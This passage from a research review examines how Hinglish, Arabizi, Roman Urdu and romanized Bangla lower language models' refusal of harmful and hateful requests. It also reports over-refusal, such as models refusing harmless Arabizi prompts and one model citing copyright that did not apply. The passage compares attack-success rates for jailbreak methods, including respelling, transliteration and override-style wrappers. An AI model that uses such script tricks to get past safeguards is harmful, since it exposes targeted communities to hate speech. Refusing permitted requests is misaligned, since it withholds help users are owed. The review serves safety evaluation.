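The previous section left open whether mixing two languages would work as well as mixing many. Aswal and Jaiswal give a partial answer, because they also converted their 460 requests into ten-language mixtures using the method of Yoo and colleagues. They compare these mixtures with respelled Hinglish, which did better on every model. Hinglish in ordinary spelling is the fairer comparison for judging the effect of mixing alone. Both sets of requests below use the same hypothetical wording.

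| Model | Attack success, ten languages | Attack success, Hinglish | Relevance, ten languages | Relevance, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 25% | 56% | 99% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31% | 34% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 35% | 65% | 38% | 89% |
| Mistral (7B) | 52% | 74% | 34% | 94% |

Hinglish prompts were slightly more effective at getting around refusals than prompts mixing ten languages on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and much more effective on Gemma and Mistral. The models also interpreted Hinglish correctly far more often. Yoo and colleagues found the opposite trend, but few of their language pairs included English. A well-formed sentence in two languages that a model handles well seems to be at least as effective as a jumble of ten.

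### Images of religious and caste hatred

The same paper's test of three image generators comes closest to directly measuring hate speech in Hinglish. It covered ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o expanded ten handwritten samples into 20 requests for each of five categories, including religious hatred and caste hatred. The figures below are for requests sent without a jailbreak instruction.

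| System | Kind of hatred | English | Hinglish | Respelled Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Religious | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| ChatGPT | Caste | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Religious | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Caste | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Religious | 35% | 30% | 55% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Caste | 5% | 10% | 45% |

Each category had 20 requests with one response each, so every rate must be a multiple of 5%. But one printing of the results gives 0.24 for ChatGPT on religious hatred in Hinglish and for Gemini on caste hatred in English. Another printing gives 0.25 for the ChatGPT entry and differs from the first in the same way elsewhere. The 0.24s are almost certainly misprints for 0.25, or five requests out of 20, and the table above treats them that way.

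Across the three systems and both kinds of hatred, 25 of the 120 requests produced a harmful image in English, compared with 20 in Hinglish and 50 in respelled Hinglish. In three of the six rows, ordinary Hinglish changed the count by at most one. It lowered the count in both Gemini rows and raised it only for religious hatred on ChatGPT, from two to five. Each request was tried only once, so a change of three could easily be chance.

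Respelling had a clearer effect on two of the systems. Across both kinds of hatred, ChatGPT produced 7 harmful images out of 40 in ordinary Hinglish and 21 in respelled Hinglish, while Nano Banana Pro went from 8 to 20. Gemini went from 5 to 9, still below its 13 in English. Gemini itself refused fewer requests in Hinglish, but a separate filter blocked more of them.

These results only partly support *Code Mixologist*, which concludes that research "consistently demonstrates" the power of mixing languages within a sentence to get round safety filters. That is a fair summary of the pooled results for text requests to small models. For hateful images, mixing languages had little effect, and most of the effect came from misspelling. Asking for an image is different from asking for a hateful paragraph, and nobody checked the automated judge against human opinion on images. Even so, the image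 results are the only separate figures for hate speech, and they differ from the pooled text results, so it would be a mistake to assume that the pooled results hold for hate speech.

Research on stereotypes gives another reason for caution. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that open models showed less stereotyped association in Hinglish than in single languages, and suggests that they were trained on too little Hinglish to learn the stereotypes. The test measured the probability that models assigned to certain sentences, not whether they refused requests. If that explanation is right, though, a model could be less likely to refuse a prejudiced request in Hinglish and also less able to express the prejudice.

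### When a safe reply is only a confused one

A third group looked at what models do when they neither refuse nor comply. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes this volunteer project, which used Tiny Aya Global, a small, open multilingual model from the AI company Cohere. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters and covers more than 70 languages, according to Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*.

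The team generated harmful requests from recent news, partly so that they would not be in the model's training data. The requests cover seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, and mix English with either Hindi or Romanian. Native and near-native speakers checked them. An automated judge then classified the replies, labelling them "confused" if they were incoherent, were in the wrong language or treated the request as a translation exercise.

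Tiny Aya Global refused 66% of the mixed requests, gave confused replies to about 30%, and gave harmful replies to the remaining 4% or so. A test with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have scored it at 96% safe. If the model had understood every request, the confused replies could have been either refusals or harmful answers, so the harmful share might have been anything from 4% to 34%. The team doesn't guess where in that range it would fall, which seems right. The model refused roughly 94% of the requests it appeared to understand, a much better record than that of any model in the other two studies.

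These figures don't show the effect of mixing itself, because the post gives no rate for the same requests in plain English. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) still claims in its summary of the project that safety behaviour "shifts dramatically under code-mixed prompts". The team may have unpublished results that show this, but the published ones show only a high rate of confusion on mixed requests. The post also doesn't report results for hate speech separately, or separate the Hindi results from the Romanian ones.

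In the second half of the project, the team fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful examples, because developers expect local communities to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Harmful replies increased after as few as 50 examples. The increase was sharp with one training configuration and much smaller with another. In the models fine-tuned in English, about 44 to 45% of replies were confused, up from about 30% before fine-tuning.

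Fine-tuning therefore made the model more likely to produce harmful text and less able to handle mixed-language requests. A developer who checked only for harmful replies would miss the second problem and might mistake some confused replies for caution.

### The same direction, but not the same size

In both studies with an English baseline, mixing in Hindi raised pooled attack success, but the size of the rise sometimes differed widely, even for closely related models. Banerjee and colleagues found a rise of 26 percentage points for Llama 3.1 on the general Hindi questions, and Aswal and Jaiswal found 28 for Llama 3. For Mistral, the first study found a rise of 54 points and the second found six or seven. The mixed-language rates for Mistral were almost identical, at 73% and 74%, so the difference comes from English, where it gave harmful replies to 19% of the requests in the first study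 and 68% in the second.

Different requests, the hypothetical wording and different judges could all contribute to that. The measured effect of mixing in these studies depends as much on how well a model refuses in English as on how it handles Hindi. Compliance can increase a lot only if the model refuses most of the requests in English, so a small increase may just mean that it already refused few of them.

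All the text models tested are small, and most are old. Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 1.1 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Aswal and Jaiswal tested Gemini 3 Pro only as an image generator, though they present the weakness as extending to leading systems like it. Its results on hate prompts support the claim for respelled Hinglish but not for Hinglish in ordinary spelling. Yoo and colleagues found that larger models in the same family refused more mixed-language requests, which is some reason to expect today's large chat models to do better, but none of the three studies tested such a model on text.

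Small models still matter because people use them. Cohere designed Tiny Aya to run on a phone without an internet connection, and describes projects that use it in a voice assistant for children and in a tool that helps newcomers to a country with their paperwork. A model on someone's phone may have no separate filter, and its users often mix languages when they type questions.

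## Does writing Arabic, Urdu or Hindi in Latin letters weaken refusals by itself?

Writing in Latin letters usually weakens refusals, but models also understand romanized requests less well, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure. In two studies of Arabic and one of Bangla (Bengali), researchers sent the same harmful requests in the native script and in Latin letters, and most models handled the Latin versions less safely. A study of 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi and Urdu, appears to show the opposite, but it compared the scripts using harmless text. None of the four studies gives a separate refusal rate for requests to write hate speech.

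The Hinglish experiments changed both the language and the script, so they can't show whether Latin letters alone weaken refusals. Comparing the same prompts in Latin letters and in the native script can show this.

### The same Arabic requests in four spellings

Al Ghanim and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into standard Arabic, then converted the Arabic letter by letter into Arabizi with digits, Arabizi without digits and scholarly transliteration. They sent every version to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and sorted the replies by hand into the five types described earlier. The table combines the two types of refusal. Its last column shows unsafe answers as a share of all replies except the confused and translated ones.

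| Model and spelling | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard Arabic | 95.20% | 0% | 2.31% | 2.50% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 17.11% | 18.46% | 60.96% | 3.46% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 32.31% | 11.15% | 46.35% | 10.19% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 35.77% | 23.46% | 28.65% | 12.12% | 25.3% |
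| Claude 3 Sonnet, standard Arabic | 99.23% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 44.81% | 1.35% | 52.12% | 1.92% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 60.77% | 1.73% | 32.88% | 4.62% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 90.19% | 0% | 7.12% | 2.88% | 3.1% |

GPT-4 gave 13 unsafe answers when prompted in standard Arabic and 63 when prompted in transliteration. Claude gave one in standard Arabic and at most 24 in transliteration, with the highest count in Arabizi without digits. The paper doesn't report discrimination separately, so it's unclear how many of GPT-4's 63 unsafe answers, if any, were hateful.

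Refusals fall much more than harm rises. GPT-4 refused 95% of the requests in standard Arabic and 17% in Arabizi with digits, but the share of its responses that were unsafe rose by only one percentage point, because the digits had mostly made the requests unreadable.

Latin letters were not the only thing that weakened GPT-4's refusals. When the researchers replaced letters with digits in the English requests, GPT-4's unsafe share rose from 0.38% to 3.46%, the same as its rate for Arabizi with digits, one of the three Latin-letter forms they tested. When they added a short phrase to standard Arabic requests to nudge the model towards agreement, its unsafe share rose to 6.35%, nearly twice the rate for Arabizi with digits. The researchers nevertheless describe such techniques in their abstract as insufficient to produce unsafe content.

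The Arabizi in this test was also harder to read than the kind people type. Arabic script leaves out most short vowels, and so does a letter-by-letter conversion, so the word for "pen" became "8lm". People typing Arabizi normally include the vowels. The models might have understood natural Arabizi better, but it is unclear whether they would then have refused more or complied more. Transliteration drew the most unsafe answers from GPT-4, but Arabic speakers are also less likely to type it than Arabizi.

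### What would GPT-4 have done if it had understood?

The adjusted column is an attempt to answer this. In transliteration, GPT-4 refused 186 requests, answered 63 unsafely, misunderstood 149 and only translated or converted another 122. If we count only the refusals and unsafe answers, the unsafe share is

63 ÷ (186 + 63) = 25.3%.

The same calculation for standard Arabic gives 13 ÷ (495 + 13), or 2.6%. Transliteration made GPT-4 about ten times as likely to comply on this measure, and about five times as likely in the raw figures.

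The adjusted figure is biased, because the requests that GPT-4 misunderstood are not a random sample of the 520. Some are probably longer or depend on rarer words, and a model might refuse such requests more or less often than average. A refusal also doesn't prove comprehension, since one alarming word may be enough to cause it. If GPT-4 understood equally little of a request without such a word, its reply would probably be counted as a misunderstanding and excluded. This would leave too many refusals in the calculation and make 25.3% too low. Other biases could make it too high.

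The two adjusted figures also cover different sets of requests, 508 of the 520 for standard Arabic and only 249 for transliteration. A better comparison would check how GPT-4 answered those same 249 requests in standard Arabic.

The unsafe share in transliteration also depends on how we treat the 122 translations. A model that translates a request has understood it, at least roughly, and has done no harm beyond repeating it. If we count these requests as understood, the unsafe share falls to 63 out of 371, or 17%. If we assume nothing about the 271 excluded requests, the share could be anywhere from 12%, if GPT-4 would have refused them all, to 64%, if it would have complied with them all.

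Another experiment by Al Ghanim and colleagues suggests that the true rate is nearer the bottom of that range. They told GPT-4 always to convert transliterated text to standard Arabic and then translate it into English before answering. Its refusals rose from 36% to 83%, and its unsafe answers fell from 63 to 4. So GPT-4 could recognise most of these requests as harmful once it had worked out what they said, including most of those it had earlier misread or merely translated. But it was now translating the requests into English, where it refuses 99% of them, so the result doesn't show what it would do if it could read transliteration as easily as Arabic script.

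### Harmless requests in Arabizi

A refusal in Arabizi can also be a mistake. At least 14% of Claude's refusals in transliteration cited copyright, although the requests didn't involve copyrighted material. Claude gave the same reason when the researchers asked, in transliteration, for a blog post encouraging friendship and love. Claude's 90% refusal rate in the table is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it looks.

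The Arabizi study could not measure such mistakes because it had no set of harmless requests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) gave five small open models 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts and recorded how often each model refused. About half of the harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi versions. ALLaM and Fanar are models built mainly for Arabic.

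| Model | Harmful prompts refused: standard Arabic | Arabizi | Harmless prompts refused: standard Arabic | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM (7B) | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar (9B) | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

All five models refused fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi, and four of them refused more harmless ones. Llama 3 has the highest refusal rate in the second column, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts. The smaller Qwen model refused 23% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. Arabizi made every model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the refusal rate for harmful prompts alone would not show.

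Zbib and colleagues also tested misspelled text in Arabic script, which helps separate the effect of Latin letters from that of untidy writing. The larger Qwen model refused 73% of harmful prompts when they were misspelled and 30% when they were in Arabizi. Fanar refused 86% and 44%, respectively. For these models, changing the script reduced refusals far more than misspelling the words did.

These figures count refusals, so they don't show how much harm the models did. Annotators checked a sample of replies and found 44 in which a model had not effectively refused a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest were half-refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. Only ten of the 44 were replies to Arabizi, too few to calculate a separate rate. The automated judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, agreeing with the annotators on 77.5% of replies, compared with 90% in standard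 Arabic. Errors at that rate could account for much of Llama's ten-point drop, but surely not for the larger Qwen model's 59-point drop. The results do not separate hate speech from other harms.

### Is it the letters or the mixing?

The best comparison of transliteration and code-mixing is in Bangla. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bangla script, along with two altered versions of each. One version kept the words but wrote them in Latin letters. The other replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the remaining Bangla in its own script. Automated judges then assessed whether six newer chat models had responded appropriately.

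On average, 78.3% of the responses were appropriate in Bangla script, 77.0% in the mixed version and 68.0% in Latin letters. Changing the letters lowered the share by about ten points, and mixing languages lowered it by about one. This strengthens the suspicion that Latin letters caused part of the rise that Banerjee and colleagues found in Hindi and Bengali. However, Kabir and colleagues mixed their prompts by swapping single words, and a natural mixed sentence might affect a model differently.

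For harmful and severe requests, the appropriate response is a refusal, a safe redirection or information that strictly reduces harm. The "offensive" class includes hate speech, but it covers insulting or discriminatory statements that don't ask for harmful help, and the appropriate response to these is a useful answer. The rates below are for five of the six models, with Bangla script first and Latin letters second.

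| Model | Offensive statements | Harmful requests | Severe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.5% → 85.4% | 79.0% → 74.0% | 80.4% → 74.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.3% → 79.6% | 77.9% → 68.2% | 80.0% → 65.3% |
| Command A+ | 71.0% → 25.2% | 78.6% → 67.1% | 83.2% → 71.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% → 83.8% | 69.7% → 59.7% | 68.3% → 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% → 73.3% | 88.9% → 82.7% | 92.6% → 81.6% |

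Every model in the table did worse on harmful and severe requests in Latin letters. Four of the five responded to offensive statements about as well as before, so they could evidently still read romanized Bangla, and confusion probably doesn't fully explain their weaker responses to harmful requests. The exception, Cohere's Command A+, seldom complied with romanized harmful requests, but its rate of appropriate responses to offensive statements fell from 71% to 25%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that it often failed to understand the text. They conclude the same about the sixth model, TigerLLM, which specialises in Bangla.

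The "offensive" column, the only one that mentions hate speech, shows how a model responds to someone else's hateful words, not whether it would write its own. A request for new hateful text would belong in another class, mixed with other harms. The two judges also disagreed on about 18% of responses, which a third model then settled, so drops of five or six points, such as Gemma's, are less certain than GPT-4.1 mini's drop of 16.

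### Spotting a threat in Roman Urdu

The Urdu evidence is about whether models recognize unsafe messages. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, wrote 400 messages in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with English, and in Roman Urdu alone. A quarter express passive thoughts of suicide, and the rest describe psychological distress, threats, or coercion and manipulation. None of the categories covers hate speech. The researchers asked seven models whether each message contained a safety risk, yes or no, but didn't ask them to write anything harmful. The table shows the share of messages each model flagged.

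| Model | English | Roman Urdu with English | Roman Urdu only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged more messages in both kinds of Roman Urdu than in English, and GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Grok flagged slightly more in Roman Urdu alone. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that recognition was highest in English and fell in Roman Urdu for all the models. Only Claude Haiku and the non-reasoning Grok fell so far that the confidence intervals don't overlap. The claim holds up better for passive suicidal thoughts, where no model did better in Roman Urdu than in English and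 only GPT-4o-mini did equally well in both.

The test had no harmless messages, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored a perfect 1.00. GPT-4o-mini's rise could mean that it understood Roman Urdu well or that the unfamiliar spelling made it more suspicious. Several models refused harmless prompts more often in Arabizi, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. Some of the messages are also mild. One example of coercion says, in English, that a person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama, and a model could reasonably see no safety risk in it.

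All three versions convey the same message, but none is in Urdu's own script, so the test compares Roman Urdu with English and cannot isolate the effect of the letters. Jamil and Rafi also standardized the most inconsistent spellings, which made the text tidier than usual. Spellings vary in everyday Roman Urdu, as they do in romanized Hindi. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives "kia", "kya" and "keeya" as spellings of the word for "what". A model that handles the standardized text might still have trouble with what people actually type.

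In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label Urdu texts as hateful, offensive or normal, both in the original and in English translation. Each model labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of the texts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. The Roman Urdu texts came from a different dataset than those in Urdu script, so this test cannot isolate the effect of the letters either.

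A model's recognition rate is also a poor guide to how often it refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged the fewest Roman Urdu messages of the seven models, yet it had the highest overall rate of appropriate responses to romanized Bangla, at 80%. The languages and prompts differ, but the large contrast suggests that Haiku's 0.17 on Roman Urdu doesn't mean it would comply with four out of five threats.

### Why Latin letters seemed to help in IndicJR

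Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report that romanization made attacks less successful. They tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In the larger of the benchmark's two parts, a model has to return a structured record of whether it refuses, complies or abstains, and why. The average attack success rate there was 75.5% in native script and 41.6% in Latin letters. The rate fell in every language, from 75.0% to 39.4% in Hindi and from 80.0% to 36.9% in Urdu. It averaged 48.8% in what the paper calls mixed text, which is not code-mixing because it alternates lines of native script and Latin letters within one language.

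The researchers wrapped harmless Wikipedia passages in typical jailbreak instructions, such as telling the model to play a role or ignore earlier instructions. They counted a model as jailbroken if it went along with the task. The lower jailbreak rates in Latin letters therefore show that models became less willing or less able to carry out an oddly worded but harmless task. This fits the finding that some models refuse more harmless prompts in Arabizi, and it gives little reason to think that romanization protects against harmful requests. The benchmark also includes harmful requests about chemical weapons, biological hazards and illicit access, but not hate speech, and the paper doesn't report results for these requests by script.

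The structured format also caused many refusals. GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless prompts that contained no attack when it had to fill in the record. When the researchers removed the format and let models answer freely, such refusals disappeared for most models and attack success rose to between 93% and 100%. They didn't compare scripts in this free-form part. Because nearly every attack succeeded, Latin letters could not have raised the rate much, but any drop would have been easy to see.

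The effect of romanization also varied a good deal between models. It lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points for Gemma 2, 9 for GPT-4o and almost none for Sarvam 1 Base, a model from an Indian company that specialises in Indian languages. Sarvam's overall success rate was 96%, and the researchers conclude that specialising in these languages does not make a model safer.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Sarvam returned a valid record for only 19% of the attacked prompts, and its abstention rate was 85%. The scoring rules count an invalid record as an abstention, and an abstention isn't a success, so 96% cannot be the share of all prompts. It is probably the share of only the minority of replies with a clear decision. "Base" in a model's name also usually means that the model has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. If that is true of this one, it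 had few refusals for transliteration to weaken, and its steady rate across scripts is little evidence of how a safety-trained Indian model would behave. The paper has other unresolved problems, such as an overall rate for Llama 3.3 of 0.978 in one table and 0.45 in another.

### Understanding enough to comply

These studies disagree less than they first appear to, because a model's response to romanized text depends heavily on how much of the text it understands. A model that understands almost nothing cannot produce much harmful content, which is why Arabizi with digits barely raised GPT-4's share of unsafe answers. Better comprehension increases the danger if the model can follow a request without recognising that it should refuse. GPT-4 understood transliteration better than Arabizi with digits and gave more than three times as many unsafe answers to it. Claude 3 Sonnet understood transliteration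 better still, but it gave fewer unsafe answers to it than to Arabizi without digits, so better comprehension does not always lead to more harm.

Newer and larger models might therefore do better or worse than those tested. The Bangla results, the most recent, are mildly discouraging because models that could evidently read Bangla in Latin letters still responded less safely to harmful requests written that way. But most of the drops were between 5 and 16 points, much smaller than the collapse in refusals that GPT-4 showed in 2024.

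There is less evidence for Hindi than for Arabic or Urdu. Among these studies, only IndicJR compared Hindi in Devanagari with Hindi in Latin letters, and it used harmless text. To find out whether Latin letters alone weaken refusals of hate speech, researchers would have to send the same hateful requests in both scripts, add harmless requests on the same subjects, and count confused replies separately.

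## Why do English safety training and native-language data both miss the mixture?

A common explanation is that a model reads plenty of Hinglish or Arabizi while it learns language, but sees few examples of refusing anything written that way. This coverage argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining text, the large body of writing from which a model first learns to predict words, includes informal mixed writing, so the model learns to read it.
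2. Most of the examples that teach refusal are in English, so the model learns to refuse requests in English wording.
3. Safety data in other languages mostly uses standard spelling and script.
4. The model therefore understands a harmful request in mixed language but has seldom seen one paired with a refusal.

Published work documents that English dominates safety research, and most public safety data for Indian languages uses standard forms. The claim that models learn to read the mixture from pretraining text is largely an inference. The conclusion that English and native-language safety data both miss the mixture is also an inference, because checking it would require searching a particular model's safety data for mixed-language refusals.

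### Where models learn to read Hinglish

Some models can read Hinglish. In Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 gave relevant answers to at least 98% of the Hinglish requests they did not refuse. They likely learned this from social media, but confirming it would require counting the mixed text in a model's training data.

Developers can also teach models code-mixed language on purpose. AIKosh, an Indian government portal for AI datasets, lists 14 synthetic training datasets for ten Indian languages, in formal, code-mixed and transliterated styles. The code-mixed text includes Hinglish and Tanglish, a Tamil-English mix. A developer who trained a model on helpful answers in Hinglish but included no refusals could produce the gap described in the coverage argument, whatever was in the pretraining text.

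Mixed text may also be scarce in training data. *Safety Alignment Illusion* cites a survey that attributes models' continuing trouble with Hinglish to sparse code-switched training data and the lack of standard spelling. This would help explain the confused replies from some small models, but it fits poorly with the idea that models generally read mixed writing easily.

### Refusals are not confined to English

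The claim that safety data is mostly English has better support. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a project to build safety data and a safety classifier for Indian languages, reports that the safety signals used in these languages often come from English data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the research field relies heavily on English-centred datasets and that only a few papers address multilingual training data. Both describe published research, so the claim is less certain for any particular commercial model, whose developer may have private Hinglish safety data.

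Models can also refuse harmful requests that aren't in English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sent 199 harmful requests to four open models in English and five Indian languages. Depending on the model and language, the models refused between 60% and 93% of the requests in Indian languages. Either English refusals largely carry over to other languages, or the developers also trained the models to refuse in those languages. So, at most, the coverage argument supports the claim that refusals weaken as a request's form gets further from those in the safety data.

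### What the Indian-language data looks like

Most safety data for Indian languages comes from translation. Examples are IndicGuard, the test set in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), and a test set in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of benchmarks from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. An exception is a set of prompts that Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation, wrote for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

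| Collection | Languages | Where the text came from | Hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | Ten Indian languages | English and Hindi sources, put through Google Translate | Hate speech among general harms, plus a part on religion, caste and social identity |
| IndicSafe | Twelve South Asian languages | Written in English, translated by native speakers | Of 500 prompts per language, 49 on hate speech, 45 on religious hatred, and 45 on gender and caste |
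| Inspect India Evals, refusal test | English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Bengali | Harmful prompts translated into each language | Incitement to violence between religious or caste communities, but no category called hate speech |
| Tattle's prompts | Hindi | 2,000 prompts by 23 contributors | Hate is one of two subjects |

Translation tends to produce careful, standard text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told their translators to use a formal or neutral register unless the context required otherwise, and they sent the prompts to models in native script. The prompts drew on real statements from Twitter, the Indian social network Koo and WhatsApp, where people often mix languages and use Latin letters. The translators kept the intent of those statements but probably lost much of the way people had typed them.

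IndicGuard has about 33,400 entries per language. Bramhecha and colleagues list code-mixed conversation among the region's challenges, but the process they describe for making the data has no step that mixes or romanizes languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models with questions from XSafety, an older collection in ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. XSafety's creators translated 2,800 questions by machine, then had professionals proofread the results twice. Proofreading improves the translations, but it would also remove the irregular spellings that people use in chats.

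The gap is partial. *indic safety eval*, a test set on the sharing site Hugging Face, labels its prompts by language, script and dialect, and has a separate category for switching between scripts. But a test set only measures whether a model refuses. It doesn't teach the model to refuse unless a developer also trains on it. Most of the public collections are test sets, so they are better evidence of what researchers look for than of what models have learned.

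### What the two Indian test sets found

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent their prompts to ten models and had GPT-4o label each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Across all subjects, including 125 harmless questions in each language, 50.5% of the responses were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. A model's responses to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri present this as a severe failure of safety to transfer across languages.

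That figure makes the problem look worse than it probably is, because it requires 12 labels to match. Suppose each response had an 85% chance of getting the usual label, independently of the others. All 12 would match only

0.85¹² ≈ 14%

of the time. The labels also overlap. The guidelines for human annotators, which mirrored the judge's instructions, counted an appropriate refusal as safe but also provided a separate label for refusals. Two equally good refusals in Hindi and Tamil could therefore count as a disagreement.

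The category results are hard to use for a similar reason. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that models were most cautious about politics and religion, where more than 60% of responses were "unsafe or refusals". Unsafe responses don't show caution, so the combined figure gives little idea of how often models refused to join in religious hatred.

*Inspect India Evals* reports that all five models refused 100% of the harmful prompts in its refusal test, but the pilot used only five prompts per model. A model that refuses 55% of such requests would still refuse five out of five about one time in 20, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five prompts also can't cover all five languages and every kind of harm, so the perfect scores are almost no evidence of how the models handle incitement between communities in, say, Tamil. The paper describes its numbers as indicative.

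### Writing the data with people who know the abuse

Tattle works differently. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed the organisation for eight months in 2024 as it worked on two collections. Chandhiramowuli also helped Tattle define what its Hindi prompts should cover, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

The older collection is a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Contributors from feminist media organisations met online each week, in groups of eight to ten, to add words and annotate them. They noted how severe each slur is, whether people also use it casually, what makes it offensive, and whether it concerns gender, religion, caste, class or something else. This context matters because some words can be either abuse or banter, depending on the conversation. Uli, a browser plugin that blurs abusive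 words, uses the list, and the Mozilla Foundation reports that trust and safety teams use the data too.

A slur list is of limited use for the mixture. An exact-match program will find a romanized Hindi slur only if the list contains that spelling, and a Hindi word can be romanized in several ways. The list also doesn't help much with prejudice that uses no slurs, such as a polite argument for keeping one caste out of a village temple.

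The Hindi prompts come closer to what refusal studies need. MLCommons chose Tattle from more than 20 applicants, according to Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024). The 23 contributors use Hindi daily and work in fields such as social work, journalism, fact-checking and psychology. Many belong to marginalised communities or work closely with them. In six 90-minute workshops, they wrote prompts on hate and sex-related crimes in small groups, building on one another's ideas. Tattle wanted to show that a benchmark needs the contributors' knowledge rather than machine translation or a lay understanding of the language.

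The method seems well suited to hate speech, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues study how the contributors worked, not whether their prompts reveal more failures than translated ones. It is also slower than machine translation, since a workshop can take longer to agree on what one slur means than Google Translate takes to convert thousands of prompts into ten languages.

### Caste and religion get lost in translation

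Translation changes the language of a prompt but keeps its subject. If an English test set has questions about race in the United States, so will its Hindi version, and translating it into more languages will not add a question about caste. Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy with thousands of groups, and hostility between castes can depend on surnames, occupations or rules about marriage, details that a translation will lack if the English prompt never mentions them.

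The standard English-language tests of bias leave out caste. *Inspect India Evals* points out that BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes, covers nine categories drawn from American society, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. Its religion category also reflects little of India's religious divisions. The ministry's Indian version adds caste, region, and combinations such as gender and religion.

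One of its questions might describe a Pandit and a member of a Scheduled Caste without indicating which of them is successful. Pandit is a title associated with Brahmins, and Scheduled Caste is the official term for certain historically oppressed communities. A model that picks the Pandit as the successful one has relied on a stereotype. Only someone who knows what both terms imply could write that question.

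*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) summarises IndiBias, a test in English and Hindi that also covers caste and region. IndiBias's makers tested ten models and found that neither language had consistently less bias than the other. Local prejudice is therefore a problem in English too, which agrees with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that culture-specific questions drew many harmful answers even in English. Even a perfect Hinglish translation of every English refusal could leave a model that handles caste badly.

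Starting from an Indian language does not entirely solve the problem. Bramhecha and colleagues took their data on religion, caste and social identity from a Hindi source and used Google Translate to produce the other languages. The caste groups and religious disputes of Tamil Nadu differ from those of the Hindi-speaking north, so the Tamil data may again reflect prejudices from elsewhere.

### Measuring stereotypes in Hinglish

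*Safety Alignment Illusion*, published in August 2026, attributes the gap between languages to English-centred safety training. Its evidence is a test called INCLUDE, which has 2,604 prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish about caste, religion, region, class and other groups. Each prompt for the six open models has a blank, and the test measures whether the model finds a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word more likely there. The score is

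bias = average of max(0, L_anti − L_stereo),

where L is the loss, which is higher for words that the model finds less likely. A higher score is meant to show a stronger preference for stereotypes.

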